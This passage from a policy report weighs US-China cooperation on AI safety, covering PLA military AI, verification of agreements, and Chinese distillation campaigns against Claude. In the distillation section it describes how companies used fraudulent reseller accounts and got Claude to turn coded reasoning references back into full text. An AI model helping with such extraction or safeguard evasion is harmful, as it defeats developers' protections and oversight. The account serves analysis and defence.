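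Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result from different material in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They read more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The main theme was using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another theme was using AI to supply troops. The Chinese authors also acknowledged that data were scarce, algorithms were inadequate and commanders understood too little about AI. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what units do.

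In November 2026, two House committees added evidence from procurement records. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA sought servers that could run models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. It wanted AI for "intelligent attack" in cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking and defence, and for more ordinary work such as writing medical records.

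These sources leave little doubt that the PLA is pursuing AI across most of its work. They contain much less evidence about how many systems are in service or how well they perform. Of the uses on FDD's list, the evidence is strong for command, surveillance and cyber operations, but nuclear and biological weapons were outside the studies' scope.

### How civilian AI reaches the armed forces

Opponents of cooperation often cite military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve the armed forces. If the policy works as intended, helping a Chinese company or university also helps the PLA. Mast compares chips in China to a water supply shared by civilians and soldiers, and says he assumes anything sent for civilian use also goes to the military.

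The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress describes the policy in similar but more careful terms than Mast, who claims that everything flows to the PLA. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes it as saying that the PLA uses military-civil fusion to secure continuous support from academic and commercial AI developers, which gives it "an opportunity" to use private breakthroughs.

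The PLA's procurement requests fit the Pentagon's version better. China's state defence companies have struggled to develop AI, according to Probasco and colleagues, so the PLA has turned to commercial firms, including many that had not worked with it before. It publicly advertised what it wanted in surprising detail, which it would hardly need to do if it automatically received everything Chinese companies made.

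The House committees also found that people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The visits suggest a working relationship but are weak evidence about what Zhipu supplied.

The difference between Mast's version and the Pentagon's may not matter much to an American official deciding what to share, because the PLA can benefit even if a Chinese company doesn't hand everything over. It can buy the company's products or download the models it releases. That is a good reason to treat a Chinese laboratory as a possible military supplier. It is less obviously a reason to refuse a phone line for the two countries to warn each other about a dangerous AI accident, since the line would not give the PLA any technology to build with.

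Refusing to cooperate with China does not cut off its access to American AI. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train systems for defence purposes.

### Surveillance and influence

The PLA also requested surveillance tools, including software to recognise people by their faces or walk and tools to recover deleted data. Some of this was for guarding bases, but Probasco and colleagues found that many documents concerned internal security, including the surveillance of populations. Because the requests came from the military, they provide little information about the police and intelligence services, the obvious place to look for the full extent of Chinese surveillance.

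This evidence affects the case for cooperation differently from the evidence about weapons. De la Bruyère and Picarsic worry that Beijing would use its participation to shape standards that permit its human rights abuses. That is a reason to keep China from writing rules on surveillance, but a much weaker reason not to discuss biological weapons with it, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would not improve a facial recognition camera.

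The procurement requests also included technology for making and detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. According to an earlier Pentagon report, Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda, and AI could fill the gap. American intelligence agencies judged in their 2025 threat assessment that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*.

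These are again mostly plans. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon's description of two campaigns around Taiwan in 2024, in which China spread disinformation through both official accounts and accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens. The quoted passage does not mention AI. China clearly runs influence operations and wants to use AI for them, but it is uncertain how much AI has changed them so far.

### The American military uses AI too

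An obvious reply is that the United States also uses AI for military purposes and enlists commercial AI companies, so these practices cannot be what makes China unfit for cooperation. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini, with Elon Musk's Grok to follow. Probasco and colleagues compare the PLA's decision aids with America's Maven Smart System. Mast himself praised a new Pentagon strategy that calls for supremacy in AI.

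Mast and Banks would answer that it matters who has the weapons. Mast called America the superhero and China the supervillain, and Banks described AI as a "moral race". In more concrete terms, the PLA is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, and China's government can demand more from its companies than Washington can from American ones. Banks mentioned a recent "dust-up" between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and a Chinese developer seems very unlikely to quarrel with the PLA in public.

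This answer is reasonable for the United States and its allies, which have to plan for what a rival might do to them regardless of what they are building themselves. It will persuade fewer of the governments that fear both China and the United States, or neither. It justifies keeping weapons from China, but it doesn't show that the two sides have nothing to discuss.

Some of the researchers who documented the PLA's ambitions nevertheless favor talks with China. Probasco and colleagues want Washington to counter Chinese decision aids but also to discuss the responsible use of such tools with Beijing, so that neither side starts a war by mistake because of its software. They think binding commitments are unlikely and hope for minimum technical standards. Wang and colleagues found little discussion in PLA journals of uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, and suggest both as subjects for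 talks. A military that adopts AI quickly but writes little about how it might go wrong endangers its rivals, which gives them a reason to raise the subject.

Former American officials told Chow (2026) that Washington could also learn from talks about China's advances and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A column on the conservative site Townhall (2026) argued that a shared threat could make limited coordination possible even without trust. McGuire is more doubtful about military AI. He approves of the 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but suspects that neither country would give up AI's advantages anywhere else.

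### Depending on Chinese systems

Members of Congress have since extended Vance's Paris warning about dependence on authoritarian suppliers to American companies. In November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. Their committees had spent seven months investigating American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Many of these models are cheap and capable, and the committees asked whether American companies had an affordable domestic alternative.

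According to ChinaTechNews, the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They also want a standard that lets buyers see which model a product contains. These are purchasing rules, and Washington could adopt all of them while holding talks with Beijing.

The risk of depending on Chinese AI varies by product. Banks imagined a Chinese household robot that stops washing the dishes after its owner posts something in favour of Taiwan. A device or online service carries that risk if its maker can alter it remotely. But a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. The company would still rely on Chinese developers for the next version, and it cannot easily tell whether training has left hidden biases or weaknesses in the current one. For a power grid, the possibility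 of such hidden flaws may alone be reason enough to choose another supplier.

Foreign users depend on American AI as well, and American politicians want them to. Mast told his committee that American models dominated world markets and American cloud companies powered AI worldwide. His AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries, also "anchors allies and partners to American AI systems", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Banks said Trump's deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were partly meant to make those countries rely on American AI instead of China's.

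China does not intend to stay dependent on America. In its testimony, FDD ridicules the idea that Nvidia could make China "addicted" to its chips, and quotes a Chinese industry leader who said his country imports technology to catch up. Other governments could reasonably decide not to stay dependent on either the United States or China. American allies have good grounds to prefer American systems, since they already trust Washington with their defence. Countries outside those alliances have less reason to, and they have seen from the chip controls that the United States is willing to cut off a buyer.

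## Can safety knowledge be shared without strengthening a rival's AI?

Opponents of cooperation fear that China would learn too much from it. The two FDD fellows cite the theft of Westinghouse's reactor designs, which followed a formal agreement. The largest alleged transfers in AI, however, did not require one. American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers copied abilities from American models by sending them millions of requests, often through fake accounts.

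Some safety research would help a rival build stronger AI, but agreeing on procedures for managing risks or reporting accidents mostly would not. The danger of leaks is therefore a good reason to choose subjects carefully, but not a strong one to refuse all cooperation.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

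A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, making it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough examples, the student can often solve similar problems it has never seen. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to earn better grades.

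The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it helps the student learn how to reach an answer, so AI companies try to hide it. Anthropic's Claude models return a coded reference instead of their full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

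Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's own weights, or the methods its makers used to train it.

### The American allegations

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

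Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. It says Chinese developers reach the model through resellers, who open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it.

In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had counted 151 million exchanges for May to July and was accusing seven Chinese companies in all.

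| Company | Minimum exchanges with Claude, disclosed February 2026 | Minimum exchanges with Claude, disclosed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
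| MiniMax | 13 million | No new count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

These counts are a poor measure of how much ability the Chinese companies gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi models, though it also saved at least some of the replies for training.

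That practice leaked Chinese information to an American company. Anthropic found that one Moonshot customer, which it thought was probably affiliated with the PLA, had submitted surveillance data that a network of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu had collected on one person.

On 8 September 2026, the US government added its own accusation that six Chinese companies were conducting industrial-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

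Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on material taken from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which existed when DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both its models, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The error is a reason for caution about the advisory's broader claims, including the one about the companies' core strategy, but it does not undermine the basic accusation, since Anthropic reported similar campaigns from its own records.

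### China's replies and the public evidence

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said China and the US should work together more. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, also quotes the ministry urging Washington to avoid "smears".

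China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

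In June, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic and the American agencies agree, but that does not answer the accusation about false identities and stolen cards. Fortune (2026) linked the dispute to a longer debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Paying with a stolen card is fraud everywhere, but distilling a competitor's model without permission may only break its terms of use.

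Anthropic has published a good deal about how the campaigns worked. It says it traced them through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It also argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective by hiding how much Chinese companies depend on American technology.

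Large-scale distillation very probably took place, but how far it explains China's progress is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in the country's wider AI sector. In Anthropic's experiments, fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected produced significant gains, so the contribution could be large. But a company can distil heavily and still owe much of its success to its own research.

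### What distillation implies for cooperation

The United States and China held no official AI dialogue while these campaigns were under way, so avoiding cooperation did not protect American models. The advisory's three main recommendations are all for companies: detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence about them. Such defences can work. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

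An opponent of cooperation could fairly reply that one leak does not justify another. The useful comparison is therefore between what China can already get and what cooperation would add. Distillation captures how a model on the market behaves, but it does not reveal unreleased models, secret test questions or the details of a laboratory's security. Specialists might disclose these while working together, so that information needs protection, but withholding published safety research from China would achieve very little.

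Anthropic's findings also give Washington a reason to care about safety in Chinese laboratories. The company reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, one trained on Claude's outputs. Its research also suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it is trained on hardly mention those subjects. If so, Chinese companies may be acquiring these abilities without the protections American companies built around them. Washington could try to stop the copying and tighten chip restrictions, as Anthropic wants, and still want Chinese developers to test their models for these dangers.

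But the accusations have made cooperation politically harder. Treasury Secretary Bessent calls distillation intellectual property theft, and Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis thought this could cause tension when Trump and Xi met in September 2026 (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026, in *AI Safety*).

### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared the dangers of working together on different subjects. They considered four risks:

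1. The research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
2. It could help the rival more than the leader.
3. It could expose other national secrets. A study of AI-assisted cyber-attacks, for example, might require details of a country's computer networks.
4. It could give a hostile partner a chance to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

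Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system or the resources behind it. One example is confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which looks relatively safe because it tests a claim without improving the model. The same is true of methods for proving that an audit is accurate or for marking images as AI-generated. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is a partial exception because it might reveal properties that the developer did not know about.

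Verification research has other dangers. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also acknowledge that designing checks for chips could require deep knowledge of the hardware. This may be a bigger obstacle for the United States than their generally favourable judgement suggests, because chips are where it tries hardest to preserve its lead.

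The second subject was shared protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice. Governments could agree on how developers should assess risks and what counts as an AI incident. They could also agree, without revealing anyone's defences, on how to protect a model's weights from theft. They could review published science together too, and thirty countries, including the United States and China, have already contributed to an international report on AI safety. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them need not reveal secrets or improve anyone's models.

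The greater danger with protocols is political, because governments sometimes shape international standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite China's use of telecommunications standards as an example, but they consider such misuse the exception and say the most influential standards bodies still work well.

They were more cautious about infrastructure, the shared computers and software researchers use. A joint computing centre could help a partner build dangerous systems as easily as study safe ones. General research software poses the same risk to a lesser degree. Simple testing software, such as the Inspect program from Britain's AI Safety Institute, carries much less risk.

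They also worried about evaluations, which test what models can do and how safely they behave. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers need to get its best performance, and their techniques may help developers improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Tests for biased or false content reveal much less, as does basic research on whether tests are reliable.

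Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour verification and protocols, though they do not rule out the other two. They base their ranking on argument and historical examples, and did not measure how much information each kind of work leaks. They also did not compare the benefits. The safest subjects could be the least useful, since writing down what everyone already knows may not change anyone's behaviour. But a common definition of an AI incident would have some immediate value if the two governments were to warn each other about accidents.

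### The comparison with nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for such locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could start a nuclear war alone, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

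RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue that a country can protect itself by making its rival's technology safer. It adds that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped, and that a lack of contact made later cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. American and Chinese experts might therefore benefit from getting to know each other now, even if they share little technical information at first.

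But unlike a lock on a bomb, much AI safety research makes the technology itself more capable. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to earn better ratings. This method can train a model to support freedom and equality, or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

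The nuclear lock was also a finished device that worked, and AI developers have nothing as dependable to give a rival. Bucknall and colleagues say current safety methods offer limited guarantees and note that people can still bypass models' safeguards. The United States would mostly be sharing unfinished research, which is harder to separate from work on more capable AI.

American officials decided against sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to launch. Similarly, if AI became easier to control but was still unreliable, the PLA might give it more military responsibility. This is a stronger objection to improving the general reliability of Chinese models than to helping China stop them from assisting terrorists.

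Supporters of sharing sometimes argue that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect unpublished methods, but it doesn't apply once a method is public, because there is no lead left to protect.

RAND would rather start with non-technical subjects, such as reporting incidents, managing risks and running a safety institute. It thinks the United States could also learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND is warier of technical cooperation than Bucknall and colleagues are, but both would allow work on shared procedures.

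### Sorting the contents of a biological test

Suppose American and Chinese officials want to compare how they test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is a hard case because the subject is one of the most sensitive in AI safety, but the officials would not have to share the whole test.

In one common design, testers recruit people with little scientific training and give half of them access to the model. Everyone tries to answer questions about producing a dangerous organism. Experts grade the answers without knowing who had help, and the difference between the two groups' scores shows how much the model contributed. Based on the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify, the contents can be sorted roughly as follows.

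| Part of the test | Could they share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Method: choice of participants, comparison group, rules for grading | Yes | It is ordinary research practice and does not explain how to make anything |
| Result categories, from no meaningful help to serious help | Yes | Both countries could use them without revealing what any model knows |
| One model's results | The category only, after fixing any urgent weakness | Detailed scores would show where the model is most useful to an attacker |
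| Questions, correct answers and grading notes | No | They contain dangerous knowledge and could help train a model in it |
| Techniques for drawing out the model's best performance | No | They could make other models more capable |
| Model details: weights, design and known ways around safeguards | No | They would help someone copy or misuse the model |

The questions would be dangerous even if everyone involved meant well. Anthropic describes a grant application, drafted with Claude, to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken such a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make one more harmful.

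The result categories could be useful without the questions. China did not sign the Seoul ministers' plan to work out thresholds for severe risk, but common categories would let Chinese and American developers mean the same thing by "serious help". The two governments could also agree on what a developer should do in each category, such as delaying a model's release until it has better safeguards.

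If both sides kept their questions secret, neither could tell how hard the other's test was. Either country's model might get a reassuring result because the questions were too easy. The two sides could compare their grading on harmless biology questions, but that would not show whether the secret ones were hard enough. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure systems that keep test questions private during an evaluation. If these systems become reliable, each country might be able to run its own secret questions on the other's models. Until then, each would have to take the other's results partly on trust.

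## Would an AI agreement with China hold, and could it be checked?

If American and Chinese officials compared biological tests but kept the questions secret, each side would have to take some of the other's results on trust. McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks trusting Beijing would be a mistake. He calls an effective agreement on AI safety "unattainable" as long as China believes it can catch up with the United States and does not fear punishment for breaking an agreement.

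He is probably right about any agreement that would slow China down today, but he goes too far in saying that nobody could verify one. Inspectors with access to data centres could check a good deal about very large training runs, though they could not rule out smaller hidden ones. Much of the equipment they would need is still being designed. A promise needs much less checking when each government has its own reasons to keep it.

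### Why McGuire expects an agreement to fail

McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia, thinks Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. He says leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also says China has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make.

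China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963, nine months after the crisis, the US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a limited ban on nuclear tests. The ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could also start with what each side can detect from outside and leave the rest for later.

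McGuire's own argument suggests that verification is possible. He expects China to comply once it is far enough behind, because it would fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. If those models could detect violations, the ability to check an agreement depends partly on technology and effort.

The distrust is mutual. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in July, in which people were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. When an interviewer asked Vance whether America would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which both sides might prefer a deal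 but neither can be sure that the other will keep it.

### Two promises without inspectors

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Shortly before Xi's visit, Obama's officials had made it known that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking.

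The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed, and some groups may have become better at hiding. By late 2018, when the two countries were in a trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. American prosecutors then charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security.

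The 2015 deal probably helped for a year or two, and the threat of sanctions probably helped produce it, which supports McGuire's view that Beijing responds to pressure. But the benefit did not last, and Elly Rostoum, a contributor to Lewis and colleagues, says that if the deal ever had any teeth, they are "pretty much gone now".

The United States could at least tell that China had broken its promise, because companies found intruders in their networks and security firms traced them to China. If a government secretly trained a forbidden AI model, there would be no victim to report it.

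The second promise dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave the other a way to check, and it is hard to imagine one, since inspectors would have to examine a rival's nuclear command system. The promise may well hold anyway, because no leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. For the same reason, it is little evidence of whether China would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

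The nuclear promise is also narrow, covering the final decision but not the systems that inform it. American and Chinese security experts have since warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that will work.

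### Why a data centre is harder to inspect than a missile

An AI agreement would be harder to check than a limit on missiles. Missiles are large and have one purpose, and inspectors can count them without learning how to build them. But the same chips in an AI data centre can train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were calculating, which could expose the owner's most valuable secrets, such as its model weights and training data.

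Showing that a country trained a certain model is fairly easy if it cooperates, but checking an agreement would also require showing that it trained no others, which means accounting for all its computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on what a country declares from checks for anything it has left out.

A limit on computing power that is strict enough today may be too loose in two years, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less. Developers are also learning to spread training across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

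The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, which makes AI easier to monitor in this respect than many other technologies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI hardware need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed.

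### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. These inspections would show whether declared chips had gone missing, but not whether a country had declared all its chips.

A chip could also report its own location. It would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the time each reply took would show roughly where the chip was. This could reveal less about a data centre than a visit would, but each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think new chips would probably need better protection against tampering before rivals could rely on this method.

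Many chips are already in circulation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located the data centres for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres.

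Inspectors would also have to look outside China. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. The countries that host those chips would have to take part in the checks, or China could break an agreement there even if it complied at home.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 can fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

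A hidden site at the limit of detection, with 10,000 H100 chips, could perform roughly 4 × 10^18 operations per second in a large training run. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in such a run. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The site would pass the strictest limit in about three days but would need almost eight years to reach the loosest. Satellites could therefore help enforce a loose limit much better than a strict one.

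These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could in theory train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. The main obstacle is that the hardware needs frequent repairs by hand during large training runs. A data centre in a mine would be easier to repair and easier to hide during construction, but it might be easier to detect once built.

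### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they could measure its electricity use and compare that with the work its owner has declared. This is a weak check on its own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested it on Nvidia's A100 chips against an owner who was trying to cheat. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions studied, with inspectors able to re-run the declared work, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is still equivalent to almost 6,000 chips.

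Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips, or between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record data passing in and out of the data centre, but it is so far only a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method, limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

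Training records would provide more detail. The developer would save its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model, then give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record so that nobody could change it later without being detected. Inspectors would re-run randomly chosen segments of the training and compare the results with the records. They would also add up the computing time in all the records to see whether any of the data centre's capacity was unexplained.

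*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends this kind of random sampling because it keeps costs down. If 1% of the segments were false, inspectors who checked 300 segments would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. But a developer might design data or code to fool the re-run, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

The inspectors would also need somewhere to re-run the work. Neither side would send its secrets to a computer the other controlled, so they would have to build a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cryptography may help because, as the legal site Lawfare explains, one side could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result was correct without revealing the data.

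### Whistleblowers and spies

People are the other source of evidence, since a secret AI project would need researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but do not know how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are.

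*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments will sign a strict agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, and that this fear will probably lead some people to report violations. That seems optimistic for China, where someone who exposed a secret state project to foreigners would risk a very long prison sentence or worse. A whistleblower programme would need to give people a safe way to report, and perhaps to leave the country.

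Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without Beijing's permission by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and breaking into networks, and they may already know much more than public researchers do. But they are often unwilling to reveal how they know something, so other governments may not believe their accusations.

| Check | What it would detect | What it would miss | Readiness in 2026 |
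|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips that go missing | Chips the country never declared | Usable now, given access |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that move without permission | Older chips; false reports from hacked ones | Needs more secure chips |
| Satellite images | Data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller or well-hidden sites | Usable now |
| Power and network monitoring | Large gaps between declared and actual work | Considerable hidden work, if inspectors rely on power alone | Experiments and designs |
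| Re-running training records | False accounts of declared training | Training on undeclared chips | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that someone reports | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, effect uncertain |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | Unknown | In use, but hard to share |

Publicly known technical checks have not matured much. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they had studied needed years of research. Shih, Song and colleagues still concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that practical arrangements would require more research and testing. Their group includes specialists from China and the West, so people on the two sides can at least work on the problem together.

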